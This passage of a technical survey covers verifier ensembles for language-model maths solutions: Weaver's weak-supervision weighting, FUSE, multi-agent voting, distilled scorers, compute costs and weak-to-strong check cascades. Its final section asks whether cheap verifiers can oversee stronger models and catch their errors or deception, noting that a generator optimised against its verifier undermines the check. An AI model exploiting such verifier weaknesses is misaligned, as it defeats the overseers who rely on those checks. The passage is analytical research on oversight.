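| All of three, independent errors | 51.2% | 2.7% | 19.0 | 89% |
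| Any of these rules, fully shared errors | 80% | 30% | 2.7 | 53% |

Requiring all three verifiers to agree gives the highest ceiling, even though it rejects almost half of the correct solutions. Those rejections matter little if the generator can supply more candidates. Real verifiers' errors are partly correlated, so the benefit of adding a verifier depends on how often its mistakes differ from those of the others.

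### Equal votes from differently prompted verifiers

Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025), in *Multi-Agent Verification*, gave every verifier an equal vote. They made the verifiers by prompting ordinary language models, such as Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, in different ways. Some gave an immediate verdict, some worked through the solution step by step, and some checked a single aspect, such as the calculations or unit conversions. Each verifier approved or rejected every solution, and the system submitted the one with the most approvals. They used 100 validation problems to choose the verifiers for mathematics.

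In one example, five verifiers judged a wrong solution by Gemini 1.5 Pro, and three found the mistake. Of the other two, one gave its verdict without any reasoning. The other was checking unit conversions and approved the solution because the problem had no units to convert. Such an automatic approval does no harm when the system ranks solutions by their number of approvals, because every candidate receives it. If the system accepts any solution that a majority of verifiers approve, the automatic approval makes wrong solutions more likely to be accepted.

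Lifshitz and colleagues tested the method on 300 MATH problems with 16 candidates each. It beat majority voting for six of the eight generators, by up to 7 points, and a trained reward model for seven. For GPT-4o, the strongest generator, it scored 76.3%, below both majority voting (77.3%) and the reward model (80.7%). It also fell behind majority voting for GPT-4o-mini, which served as a verifier too.

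Lifshitz and colleagues present their results as evidence that many small verifiers can improve a stronger generator. In mathematics, the best support is Gemini 1.5 Pro's gain of 2.4 points over majority voting, or about seven problems. The result for GPT-4o fits the earlier finding that strong generators' errors are harder to catch, and extra votes from similar verifiers don't seem to have overcome this difficulty.

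### When extra votes lower accuracy

Extra votes can make selection worse. Iyengar examined the eight language-model judges that accepted about half of the wrong solutions on MATH-500. Of the 11,015 wrong solutions, a third were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. If each judge had accepted 50.7% of wrong solutions independently of the others, only about 15% would have been accepted by that many. The judges therefore tended to accept the same wrong solutions.

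Iyengar derives the exact condition under which more votes lower the precision ceiling. Let T₁ and F₁ be the chances that a single vote accepts a correct and a wrong solution, and let T_k and F_k be the chances that a majority of k votes does. Acceptance multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by T₁/F₁ with one vote and by T_k/F_k with k votes. The ceiling falls if the second ratio is smaller, which is the same as saying

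F_k/F₁ > T_k/T₁

In words, extra votes do harm when they increase the acceptance of wrong solutions by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones.

One of his examples shows how this can happen. Suppose 60% of wrong solutions are deceptive and have a 75% chance of approval on each vote, while the other 40% have a 5% chance. A single vote then accepts 47% of wrong solutions. With very many votes, the majority accepts every deceptive solution and no other wrong ones, so the rate rises to 60%. Suppose also that 90% of correct solutions are always approved and the rest never are, so extra votes don't change how many are accepted. If the generator solves the problem 40% of the time, the extra votes lower the ceiling from 56% to 50%.

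Majority voting can still help when it raises the false positive rate, though. If every correct solution instead gets approval from 60% of votes, a large majority vote accepts all of them. This gain outweighs the extra false positives, so the ceiling rises from 46% to 53%.

Iyengar tested the condition on real judges by comparing one vote with a majority of nine, drawing a judge at random for each vote. On MATH-500, nine votes raised the acceptance of correct solutions from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of 1.026, and the acceptance of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.052. These pooled rates meet the condition, but the harm was slight. The ceiling fell on 61% of problems, but its average hardly changed, and the accuracy of the submitted answers changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. On the science questions in GPQA, nine votes reduced the acceptance of wrong solutions by a quarter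 and raised accuracy by 4.8 points with 64 candidates.

Majority voting can fail even when the verifiers' errors are independent, because it pushes any acceptance rate above one half closer to 1. For example, if three independent verifiers each accept 95% of correct solutions and 60% of wrong ones, their majority accepts 99% and 65%. Acceptance by the majority then multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by 1.53, compared with 1.58 for a single verifier. Requiring all three to approve would multiply the odds by 4.0.

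An equal vote undervalues rejections from lenient verifiers. With the average rates of the MATH-500 judges, an acceptance multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by about 1.8, while a rejection divides them by about 7, so one rejection should outweigh three acceptances. A better method would weight each verdict by how informative it is, but this requires knowing each verifier's error rates.

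### How Weaver estimates which verifiers to trust

Jon Saad-Falcon and colleagues designed Weaver, the method in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, to estimate those rates with very few labelled answers. It borrows from weak supervision, a set of statistical techniques for producing training labels from several unreliable sources. It works in five steps:

1. Every verifier scores every candidate solution. Reward models give numbers, while judges reason in writing and then give a yes-or-no verdict.
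2. Weaver rescales the numerical scores to run from 0 to 1 and converts each one to a vote by applying a threshold.
3. It drops verifiers that accept too many or too few solutions to be informative. If between 20% and 80% of solutions are correct, it keeps only verifiers whose acceptance rates are also in that range. If more than 80% are correct, it drops only those that accept fewer than 20%, and if fewer than 20% are correct, only those that accept more than 80%.
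4. It estimates each remaining verifier's true and false positive rates from how often the verifiers agree with one another.
5. It uses Bayes' rule to combine the votes into a probability that each solution is correct, and submits the solution with the highest probability.

Weaver uses a small labelled set, about 1% of the benchmark, to set thresholds and estimate π, the overall share of correct solutions. For MATH-500, this set is five problems with 100 solutions each. *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (2026) adapts Weaver to spatial layouts and also lets verifiers abstain, which would suit a verifier that finds no units to check.

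The fourth step may seem impossible without an answer key. But if the verifiers' errors are independent, two verifiers can agree more often than chance only because both are responding to whether the solution is correct. The covariance of their votes, which measures this extra agreement, is

Cov(i, j) = π(1 − π)(t_i − f_i)(t_j − f_j)

where t and f are the true and false positive rates of verifiers i and j. With three verifiers there are three such equations, and they can be solved for each verifier's t − f:

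(t₁ − f₁)² = Cov(1, 2) × Cov(1, 3) / (π(1 − π) × Cov(2, 3))

Suppose that half the solutions are correct and the three covariances are Cov(1, 2) = 0.1, Cov(1, 3) = 0.04 and Cov(2, 3) = 0.025. Then (t₁ − f₁)² is 0.64, so t₁ − f₁ is 0.8. If the first verifier accepts half of all solutions, t₁ + f₁ must be 1, which gives t₁ = 0.9 and f₁ = 0.1. This estimate doesn't require anyone to check the verifier's verdicts. With more verifiers, there are more equations than unknowns, and Weaver finds the rates that best fit all the equations.

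The square does not determine the sign, so −0.8 fits as well as 0.8. Verifiers that were usually wrong would agree with each other as often as verifiers that were usually right. Weaver therefore relies on the assumption that most of its verifiers are better than chance, which is one reason it drops the poor ones first.

The final step extends the odds formula to many verifiers. Weaver starts from the odds that a random solution is correct, π/(1 − π), and multiplies them by t/f for each verifier that accepts the solution and by (1 − t)/(1 − f) for each one that rejects it. Acceptances from two verifiers with t = 0.8 and f = 0.3 multiply the odds by 7.1. A rejection from a better verifier, with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, divides them by 9. A solution with all three verdicts is therefore slightly less likely to be correct than a random one, even though two of the three verifiers accepted it.

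### Results on MATH-500

In the main experiment, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and Weaver combined 33 reward models and judges. A smaller experiment used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the generator and only verifiers with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report these results on MATH-500:

| Method | 70B generator, verifiers up to 72B | 8B generator, verifiers up to 8B |
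|---|---|---|
| First sample | 78.0% | 49.8% |
| Majority voting over answers | 83.0% | 69.0% |
| Top reward model on RewardBench | 78.2% | 73.8% |
| Unweighted average of the top ten reward models on RewardBench | 75.4% | 70.2% |
| Multi-Agent Verification | 81.3% | 65.4% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 80.0% |
| Coverage | 98.6% | 99.2% |

With the larger generator, Weaver selected a correct answer on 52 more of the 500 problems than majority voting did. It selected a wrong answer on 26 problems that had at least one correct candidate, a generation-verification gap of 5.2 points, compared with 15.6 for majority voting.

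Multi-Agent Verification fell behind majority voting in both experiments. In the larger one, the verifiers were all copies of Llama 3.3 70B with different prompts, so the model was judging its own solutions. Changing only the prompt may not produce very different errors.

Another of their comparisons on MATH-500 gave a similar result. The best single reward model selected correct answers 94.4% of the time with one score per solution and 93.2% with five scores from five prompts. The five most accurate reward models together reached 95.4%. For judges, the corresponding figures were 90.2%, 88.1% and 93.4%. Accuracy improved only when the additional scores came from different models, although some of these differences amount to only a few problems. Repeated checks by one model were much more useful in the experiments on generative verifiers, probably because those checks varied at random.

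The best single reward model also did slightly better than Weaver, but identifying it required the correct answers. A developer who relied on the RewardBench ranking would have chosen a model that scored 78.2%, barely better than taking the first sample. Weaver's advantage on this benchmark was that it came close to the best verifier without anyone having to know in advance which one that was.

The contribution of the weighting is less clear. The unweighted average in the table did badly, but it included only ten reward models, chosen by RewardBench rank. Elsewhere in the paper, an unweighted ensemble reached 92.4% on MATH-500, one point below Weaver. For mathematics, having suitable verifiers may therefore have mattered more than giving them the right weights. In the same comparison, weighting made a larger difference on GPQA, where Weaver scored 73.2% and the unweighted ensemble scored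 66.2%.

Learning the weights from labels requires many more labels. A logistic regression trained on 1% of them reached only 70.5% on MATH-500. With all the labels, which no working system could have, it reached 93.1% using the verifiers' yes-or-no votes and 97.2% using their original scores. The second figure is close to coverage, so the scores together contained nearly enough information to solve the selection problem, and converting them to votes discarded some of it.

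Weaver's result depends on which verifiers are dropped, and that is hard to decide with so few labels. It scored 90.4% with all verifiers kept, 93.4% without those that mostly rejected solutions, 83.4% without those that mostly accepted them, and 90.8% without either kind. The generator's solutions were correct 78.0% of the time, so Weaver's stated rule would drop both kinds. The reported 93.4% matches dropping only the verifiers that mostly rejected solutions. Under the rule, that variant applies when more than 80% of solutions are correct, and an estimate from five problems could easily fall on either side of 80%. In a separate test, Weaver scored 90.4% with 1% of the labels and 92.4% with 5% or more. A realistic score for this method is probably between 90% and 93%, which is still well above majority voting.

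### Are small verifiers enough?

The main experiment does not show that small verifiers can judge a large generator, because the generator had 70 billion parameters and the verifiers had up to 72 billion. The researchers' list of tested models includes even larger judges, up to the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, although they describe the ensemble as having no model above 72 billion. Weaver also runs more than 30 verifiers on every solution, so it needs far more compute than a single verifier unless a developer trains a small model to imitate its scores.

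The experiment with the 8-billion-parameter generator is a better test because all its verifiers were small. Weaver gained 11.0 points over majority voting, slightly more than the 10.4 points it gained in the larger experiment. Its accuracy of 80.0% was also slightly higher than that of a single sample from the 70-billion-parameter generator. But it was 19 points below coverage, so on nearly a fifth of the problems the small verifiers failed to select a correct candidate when there was one.

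The two experiments look more alike when the results are expressed as odds, because in both Weaver multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about four compared with a single sample. This measure is rough, since it uses averages over problems of very uneven difficulty, but it suggests that small verifiers helped a small generator about as much as large verifiers helped a large one. However, the generator and the verifiers changed size together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

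Saad-Falcon and colleagues do not report a test in which only the small verifiers judge the 70-billion-parameter generator's solutions. If accuracy stayed near 93% in such a test, that would be strong evidence that several small verifiers can replace large ones. Experiments on single verifiers give reason for caution, since using small judges with 70-billion-parameter generators in the JETTS benchmark gave worse results than using no judge.

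Some higher figures for the small verifiers depend on knowing how difficult each problem is. Saad-Falcon and colleagues grouped the problems by difficulty and estimated the verifiers' error rates separately for each group. This raised the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter system from 80.0% to 84.3%, and to 86.5% when each reward model had its own threshold. But they measured difficulty by the share of each problem's solutions that were correct, which requires the correct answers to all the problems, not just the 1% in the labelled set. They describe this as an oracle setting, and a working system would have to estimate difficulty without those answers.

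The main result of 93.4% does not rely on this grouping. With the larger generator, grouping mostly lowered accuracy, to 87.6% with two groups and 81.2% with five. The 8-billion-parameter system may have benefited because its verifiers were less consistent from problem to problem. If so, combining small verifiers requires more information about when to trust each one than combining large verifiers does.

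### Shared errors distort the weights

Weaver's estimates are reliable only if the verifiers make independent errors. When two verifiers make the same mistakes, they agree more often, so the covariance formula overestimates their accuracy.

As an extreme example, suppose that half the solutions are correct and three verifiers each accept half of all solutions. The first is good, with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1. The other two are identical copies of a poor one, with t = 0.6 and f = 0.4. The copies always agree, so their covariance is 0.25, while each has a covariance of only 0.04 with the good verifier. The formula then estimates t = 1 and f = 0 for the copies, as if they never made a mistake, and t = 0.58 and f = 0.42 for the good verifier. The system would therefore follow the two copies and almost ignore the good one.

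A pair of copies would do much less damage among 33 verifiers, but larger groups of related models might still be a problem. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested 14 reward models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Judging by their names, eight of these are based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 or 3.1. The generator in the smaller experiment was also Llama 3.1 8B. Lu and colleagues found that verifiers accept more wrong solutions from models similar to themselves, so these verifiers could share errors with each other and with the generator.

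Saad-Falcon and colleagues report an average correlation of only about 0.02 between verifiers' scores on MATH-500, and they take low correlation as a sign of useful diversity. This does not establish that the verifiers' errors were independent. Good verifiers should correlate even when their errors are independent, because they all respond to whether the solution is correct. Two judges with independent errors and the average acceptance rates that Iyengar measured would have a correlation of about 0.23. An average near zero could mean that many of the verifiers carried little information or that positive and negative correlations cancelled out.

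In *FUSE*, Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption of independent errors more directly on Weaver's data. They applied an older statistical method that makes this assumption and uses no labels. It did worse than an unweighted average in 7 of 10 settings, which suggests that the assumption fails badly enough to matter.

Their method, FUSE, is meant to reduce the dependence between verifiers' errors before estimating how good each verifier is. It uses a test that doesn't require knowing which answers are correct. For any three verifiers, the test measures how much all three votes vary together and divides this by the covariance of the first two. If the errors are independent, the result depends only on the third verifier, so it should stay the same whichever pair is used with it. Large variation across pairs indicates shared errors. FUSE adjusts each verifier's acceptance threshold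 to minimize this variation, then estimates the verifiers' error rates from the adjusted votes.

FUSE also avoids Weaver's final assumption that all the votes are jointly independent. It considers the verifiers three at a time, estimates from each trio the probability that a solution is correct, and averages these estimates. It then trains a weighted combination of the original scores to match the averages. FUSE can do this separately for each problem, whereas Weaver normally assumes a verifier has the same error rates throughout a benchmark. The difference matters because verifiers reject more correct solutions on harder problems.

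In best-of-n tests on Weaver's data, FUSE used no labels but performed about as well as Weaver, and better than an unweighted average or majority voting. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist, it did not beat the unweighted average. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the verifiers they used there, whose unweighted average was already close to the best possible combination. Sophisticated weighting is most useful when the verifiers differ widely in quality, so a developer who can choose a uniformly good set may not need it.

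Iyengar's reanalysis provides another check on Weaver, because the released data include its combined scores. On MATH-500, he chose the answers with the highest combined scores and got results consistent with the original 93.4%. On GPQA, he got about 43%, far below the 72.1% that Saad-Falcon and colleagues report. Iyengar does not explain the difference, and the released scores may come from a different version of the method. Until someone resolves it, the evidence for Weaver is firmer in mathematics than in science.

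## What verification costs, and how far it can be cut

Weaver reached 93.4% on MATH-500 by running more than 30 verifiers on each of 100 solutions. Whether such a method is worth using depends on how much compute the verifiers need compared with the generator, because a developer could instead spend that compute on more solutions or a larger generator.

### Verification cost as a multiple of generation cost

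A language model performs about 2 floating-point operations (FLOPs) per parameter for each token it reads or writes: one multiplication and one addition. A generator with P_g parameters therefore needs about 2P_gT FLOPs to write a solution of T tokens, and a scalar verifier with P_v parameters needs about 2P_vT to read it. Dividing the second by the first leaves the size ratio:

scalar verification / generation = P_v/P_g

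A generative verifier reads the solution and then writes k checks of T_v tokens each, so it processes T + kT_v tokens:

generative verification / generation = (P_v/P_g) × (T + kT_v)/T

The formulas leave out the number of candidates because both costs grow in proportion to it. They also leave out the tokens of the problem itself, which is usually much shorter than the solution.

The table applies them to a generator with 70 billion parameters. Each check is as long as the solution, and the percentages are the compute that verification adds to generation.

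| Verifier | Reads only | Reads and writes 1 check | Reads and writes 32 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4B | 0.6% | 1.1% | 19% |
| 7B | 10% | 20% | 330% |
| 70B | 100% | 200% | 3,300% |

With nine full-length checks per solution, the 7-billion-parameter verifier uses as much compute as the generator. With 32 checks, verifying 100 solutions takes as much compute in total as generating 430 and taking a majority vote. This is why Singhi and colleagues found voting more accurate at small compute budgets. The formula assumes that the verifier reads each solution once and reuses that work for every check. If it has to reread the solution each time, 32 checks add 640% to the compute used for generation.

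Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, estimate the compute for an unusual pairing, a 1.5-billion-parameter generator with a 7-billion-parameter process verifier. For a MATH problem, 25 solutions with majority voting take an estimated 44.6 teraFLOPs (trillions of operations), and 25 solutions with votes weighted by the verifier's scores take 253.1. Verification therefore takes 4.7 times as much compute as generation, which matches the size ratio of 7 to 1.5.

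The results suggest that a verifier this large is hard to justify when compute is limited. Weighted voting over five solutions uses 52.0 teraFLOPs, slightly more than plain voting over 25. It scored 78.0% on MATH, compared with 76.5% for plain voting. On OlympiadBench, a set of harder competition problems less like the verifier's training data, the two methods scored 38.6% and 38.7%. But plain voting gains little from more samples on MATH, and weighted voting over 25 solutions reached 80.5% there and 43.6% on OlympiadBench. The same compute could generate about 30 solutions with a 7-billion-parameter model, so the smaller generator and its verifier would need to beat that option too.

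### What a FLOP count leaves out

The rule of 2 FLOPs per parameter leaves out the attention mechanism, which compares each token with earlier ones and takes more compute as the text grows. The rule therefore understates the compute needed for very long checks. For models that use only part of their parameters for each token, P should include only the parameters in use.

Memory can matter more than arithmetic. At two bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter verifier takes up about 140 gigabytes no matter how rarely it runs, while a 7-billion-parameter verifier takes up about 14 gigabytes. Saad-Falcon and colleagues used a machine with eight GPUs for each 70-billion-parameter verifier in Weaver.

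FLOPs are also a poor guide to waiting time. A model can process all the tokens of an existing solution in parallel, but it has to write new tokens one after another. A scalar verifier therefore returns its score quickly, while a generative verifier can take as long as the generator or longer. Running 32 checks in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

Training a verifier is a separate, one-time expense that includes producing the training data as well as adjusting the parameters. The more solutions the verifier scores, the less this expense adds to each one. A specially trained verifier can therefore be cheap to run on each solution but expensive overall for a developer who has only a few thousand problems to solve.

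### The cost of running Weaver's ensemble

In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, the full ensemble uses 35.35 exaFLOPs for a question with 100 candidate solutions, and a small scorer trained to imitate it uses 1.01. The paper reports the saving as 97.3% in one place and 99.97% in another.

The two percentages are consistent if each total includes about 1 exaFLOP for generating the solutions. The small scorer has 0.4 billion parameters and the generator has 70 billion, so scoring should add about 0.57% to the compute used for generation, matching the paper's figure. Generation then accounts for about 1.00 of the 1.01 exaFLOPs. Total compute falls by 97.1%, close to the first percentage. Verification compute falls from about 34.35 exaFLOPs to about 0.006, or by 99.98%, close to the second.

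The paper describes 1.01 exaFLOPs as the compute used to evaluate the samples. This figure probably includes more than scoring, because otherwise the saving could not reach 99.97%.

On this interpretation, the ensemble uses about 34 times as much compute as generation, roughly the same as one 70-billion-parameter verifier writing 32 full-length checks. Much of this probably comes from the judges, which write out their reasoning. The 21 reward models that Saad-Falcon and colleagues list have about 410 billion parameters in total, so running each of them once on every answer would take only about six times as much compute as generation.

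The absolute totals are less believable than the ratios. With one exaFLOP, a 70-billion-parameter model could write 100 solutions of about 71,000 tokens each, far longer than a normal Llama 3.3 solution.

With the compute the ensemble uses, a developer could draw about 3,500 solutions instead of 100 and take a majority vote, but this would probably not help. Saad-Falcon and colleagues fitted a curve to the accuracy of majority voting on MATH-500, and it levels off at about 82%. The curve for Weaver, the ensemble, levels off at about 94%, so by these fits voting cannot match it however many solutions are drawn.

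### Training a small scorer to imitate the ensemble

Distillation, which means training a small model to reproduce a larger system's outputs, removes most of this computation. Saad-Falcon and colleagues started from ModernBERT-Large, a model with 396 million parameters that processes text but does not generate it. They trained it to take a problem and one solution and output Weaver's estimate of the probability that the solution was correct. The training labels came from the ensemble rather than an answer key. The resulting scalar verifier has a size ratio of about 0.006, far below that of any other verifier discussed so far.

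The scorer was trained on 80% of a benchmark's data and tested on the other 20%. On MATH-500 it scored 91.4%, about 98% of the full ensemble's 93.4%. But majority voting already scores 83.0% without any verifier, so it is fairer to compare gains over majority voting. The scorer gained 8.4 points and the ensemble gained 10.4, so the scorer kept 81% of the improvement.

The result depends heavily on the amount of training data:

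| Share of MATH-500 data used for training | Accuracy of the distilled scorer |
|---|---|
| 5% | 78.4% |
| 10% | 80.7% |
| 20% | 83.9% |
| 50% | 88.2% |
| 80% | 91.4% |

With 5% of the data, the scorer was barely more accurate than submitting the first solution (78.0%), and with 20% it was about as accurate as majority voting. Better labels also helped. A scorer trained on an unweighted average of the same verifiers reached 89.1% with 80% of the data, although the unweighted ensemble was only one point less accurate than Weaver.

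Producing these labels requires running the ensemble. If the ensemble scores 80% of a benchmark's solutions and the small scorer handles the rest, verification still takes about 27 times as much compute as generation, averaged over the benchmark. The 99.97% saving applies only to problems that arrive after training, so distillation is worthwhile when a developer expects many more problems of the same kind.

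The experiment does not show how well the scorer would do on different problems. Saad-Falcon and colleagues call it "task-specific" when they introduce it and "generalizable" in their summary of the results, but they report no test on a benchmark or generator outside its training data. They also don't say whether the 80:20 split separates whole problems or individual solutions. If solutions to the same problem fell on both sides, the scorer could have learned which final answers Weaver scored highly for that problem and recognised them in the test, without judging any reasoning.

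Every solution came from one generator and every problem from one benchmark, so even with a clean split, Balcan and colleagues' guarantee for learned verifiers would not extend to other generators or benchmarks. A scorer with 0.4 billion parameters could easily depend on patterns in Llama 3.3's solutions that do not appear in another model's. A researcher could check this by training the scorer on one generator's solutions and testing it on another's, then doing the same across two benchmarks.

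### Calling the expensive verifier only for doubtful cases

A developer who does not trust a small verifier with every solution can let it decide the clear cases and send the rest to a larger one. If the small verifier uses c_w compute per solution, the larger one uses c_s, and the system refers a share s of solutions, the average compute per solution is c_w + s × c_s.

Suppose a 7-billion-parameter scalar verifier checks the answers of a 70-billion-parameter generator, and the cases it can't settle go to a 70-billion-parameter verifier that writes one full-length check. From the table above, the small verifier adds 10% to the generation compute and the large one adds 200%. If the small verifier settles 70% of cases, the average added compute is 10% + 0.3 × 200% = 70%, about a third of what sending everything to the large verifier would add. If it settles only 30%, the average rises to 150%.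 The arrangement saves compute as long as the small verifier settles more than 5% of cases.

In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) work out when to refer a solution from a weak verifier to a strong one. The weak verifier scores each solution between 0 and 1, and the system then accepts it, rejects it or refers it to the strong verifier. The strong verifier could be a human reader or an external test, and the method treats its verdict as the truth.

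Suppose that the score is calibrated, so that 70% of the solutions with a score of 0.7 are correct. Suppose also that accepting a wrong solution is as bad as paying for 10 strong checks, and rejecting a correct one is as bad as paying for 5. For a solution with score w, the expected costs are:

- accept: 10 × (1 − w)
- reject: 5 × w
- ask for the strong check: 1

The system should choose the lowest of the three. It accepts answers that score above 0.9, rejects those below 0.2 and refers everything in between. Kiyani and colleagues prove that some pair of thresholds like this is always optimal when the score is calibrated.

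To be useful, a low-compute verifier needs scores that are often near 0 or 1, a property that Kiyani and colleagues call sharpness, as well as good calibration. If half of all solutions are correct, a verifier that scores every solution 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but the system would refer every case.

### Keeping the error rates under control

Real scores are often poorly calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues designed an algorithm that adjusts the two thresholds as it runs. The user sets a limit α on the share of wrong solutions that the system accepts without a strong check, and a limit β on the share of correct solutions that it rejects without one.

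Whenever the strong check finds a wrong solution, the algorithm moves the acceptance threshold. With α = 0.15 and a step size η, the threshold rises by 0.85η if the solution scored above it and falls by 0.15η if the solution scored below it. The two movements balance when 15% of wrong solutions score above the threshold. The rejection threshold works the same way with correct solutions.

The algorithm also sends a small random share of the clear cases to the strong check, because otherwise it could not detect errors among the solutions it had accepted. If it audits one accepted solution in ten, it counts each error it finds ten times to account for errors in the solutions it did not audit.

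The guarantee holds for any sequence of problems and any generator or cheap verifier, however bad. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of wrong solutions accepted without a strong check is at most α plus a margin:

Δ = (1 + 2η/q)/(ηN) + √(2 ln(4/δ)/(Nq)) + ln(4/δ)/(3Nq)

Here N is the number of wrong solutions so far and q is the smallest audit rate. The same formula gives the margin for β if N is instead the number of correct solutions.

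With an audit rate of 10%, a step size of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the margin is about 10 percentage points after 10,000 wrong solutions and about one point after a million. In the experiments, the error rates settled close to their 15% targets much sooner than the bound guarantees.

The precision ceiling depends on these limits and on how often the generator is correct. Because the strong check makes no errors in this framework, the system accepts at least 1 − β of correct solutions and at most α of wrong ones, apart from the margin. Acceptance therefore multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by at least (1 − β)/α. With both limits at 15%, the multiplier is 5.7, which gives a ceiling of 85% if the generator solves a problem half the time but only 39% if it solves it one time in ten. With both limits at 1%, the ceiling for the harder problem is 92%. Hard problems therefore need strict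 limits, which require more strong checks.

On the hardest level of MATH, the generator wrote solutions one at a time until the system accepted one or reached its limit. Using the strong check on every solution gave 63.5% accuracy and took 2.8 strong checks per problem. The selective system took 2, a saving of 29%, and reached 60% accuracy. Kiyani and colleagues found that accuracy on this level rose roughly in line with the number of strong checks, because the weaker check's scores were seldom decisive. On easier MATH problems, the selective system came close to the accuracy of checking every solution while using a much smaller share of the strong checks.

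On small Sudoku puzzles, the system judged each digit as the generator proposed it. When the strong verifier checked every digit, the system solved 44.2% of puzzles and used an average of 5.32 strong checks on each. With both limits at 1%, it solved 43.1% with 2.87 strong checks, and at 5% it solved 42.1% with 2.06. With the weak verifier alone, it solved only 33.6%. The weak verifier was therefore much too inaccurate to use by itself, but at the 5% limits it could replace more than half of the strong checks.

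The main weakness is that the guarantee covers only the average over all solutions. A system could stay within a 15% limit by accepting 5% of wrong solutions on easy problems and 40% on hard ones, where a generator makes more errors and a low ceiling does the most damage. The decision to refer a case also depends only on the low-compute score, not on the problem or the solution. However, the audits continue for as long as the system runs, so the thresholds adapt if the developer switches to a stronger generator. With a distilled scorer and no audits, the developer would get no warning if the switch made the scores less reliable.

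### Scorers that reuse the generator's computation

Verification can also take little compute when another model has already done most of the computation it needs. Fadeeva and colleagues use two process verifiers, one to estimate whether the next step is correct and the other to estimate whether the partial solution is likely to lead to the right answer. Each has 7 billion parameters, and they share the first 24 of their 28 layers. If the system runs the shared layers only once, the pair takes as much compute as a single verifier with 8 billion parameters, instead of 14 billion.

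A scorer can reduce the compute further by using the generator's hidden states, the lists of numbers that a language model computes for each token on the way to predicting the next one. The generator has already computed these by the time it finishes a solution, so a small network can take them as input without another model having to process the text. Fadeeva and colleagues tested one such scorer, ReProbe, which Ni and colleagues introduced in 2025. It has about 20 million parameters and is trained on the hidden states of a language model whose own parameters stay fixed.

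ReProbe has 20 million parameters, about 0.013 times as many as a 1.5-billion-parameter generator, so by the scalar formula it adds about 1.3% to the compute used for generation. The 7-billion-parameter verifier adds 467%. But this comparison makes ReProbe look smaller than it effectively is, because its scores depend on the generator's 1.5 billion parameters as well as its own 20 million. If ReProbe had to score another model's solution, the original generator would first have to process that solution, which would take as much compute as a scalar verifier with 1.5 billion parameters.

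A scorer trained on a generator's hidden states can only be used by a developer with access to those states, which companies that sell a model through an online service do not normally provide. The scorer also has to be retrained for each new generator, whereas a verifier that reads text can at least be tried on any generator.

It is less clear whether such a scorer misses the same errors as the generator. Lu and colleagues found that models gain least from judging their own solutions, but a hidden-state scorer learns from labelled examples instead of relying on the generator's judgement. It could therefore detect signs of an error that the generator did not correct. However, if the generator misread the problem with complete confidence, its hidden states might contain no such sign. Fadeeva and colleagues report that guidance from ReProbe helped less on commonsense questions than on mathematics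 and logic.

### Should the larger model write or check?

A developer with one expensive model can use it to write solutions or to check solutions from a cheaper model. Zhou and colleagues describe a case in which a weak generator with a strong verifier, GPT-4o, matched a strong generator working alone and used fewer tokens.

Whether this saves anything depends on how many solutions the strong model has to judge. Suppose a verdict takes it 40% as many tokens as a solution. In Zhou and colleagues' main experiments, the verifier judged 64 candidates per problem, which would then take as many tokens as writing about 26 solutions.

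A system can stop at the first solution the verifier accepts, without collecting all 64 verdicts, and still get the accuracy that Zhou and colleagues report for accepted solutions, because the first accepted solution is as likely to be correct as a random one from the accepted pool. If the verifier accepts 60% of solutions, it reaches the first acceptance after 1.7 verdicts on average. That takes about two-thirds as many written tokens as a single solution from the strong model.

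Counting only written tokens leaves out the compute used for reading. By the cost formula, a model needs as many FLOPs to read a solution as to write one of the same length. In this example, a single verdict therefore takes 1.4 times as much compute as a solution, and 1.7 verdicts take 2.3 times as much. If the weak and strong models write solutions of similar length, using the strong model as the verifier instead of the generator doesn't save FLOPs. It may still save time, because reading is faster than writing, and money, if the provider charges less for tokens read than for tokens written.

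## Whether cheap verification can oversee stronger models

Oversight means checking a model's work well enough to catch errors and deception. This becomes difficult once the model is more capable than its checker, and research on scalable oversight looks for methods that still work at that point. Perhaps a small, trusted model could supervise a much larger one, since a distilled scorer with 0.4 billion parameters beat majority voting on solutions from a 70-billion-parameter generator.

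Moving from best-of-n selection to oversight requires four premises:

1. Someone can supply correctness labels to train or calibrate the verifier.
2. Nobody has optimised the generator against the verifier.
3. A correct final answer indicates sound reasoning.
4. The capability gaps in the experiments resemble the gaps that matter for oversight.

Benchmarks come with answer keys, so the labels are easy to obtain. In most best-of-n experiments, the generator was not trained on the verifier's scores. Outside benchmarks, the labels may be harder to obtain, and the generator may have been trained on those scores.

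### Where the labels come from

Most of the small verifiers that did well learned from labels. Khalifa and colleagues trained theirs on checks that matched human labels, and Weaver used the answers to about 1% of each benchmark. FUSE combines verifiers without labels, but showing that it worked still required an answer key.

Proofs are harder to label than numerical answers, because an expert has to read each one. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) used about 2,000 expert annotations to train a single proof verifier in *AdvancedMathBench*. Experts also disagree about what mark a proof deserves. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark 48 olympiad solutions with planted errors on a scale from 0 to 7. Two annotators gave the same mark 58% of the time and came within one mark of each other 85% of the time.

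Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, started with expert labels and gradually replaced them. Experts at first scored proofs as 0 for fundamentally flawed, 0.5 for minor errors or 1 for complete. The verifier learned to write an analysis and predict the score, with a reward of 1 minus the size of its error. A generator then trained on the verifier's scores. As the generator improved, its errors became subtler and took longer for people to find, so the researchers automated the labelling:

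1. The verifier writes many independent analyses of the same proof.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a flaw, the model checks several times whether the flaw is real, and the majority decides.
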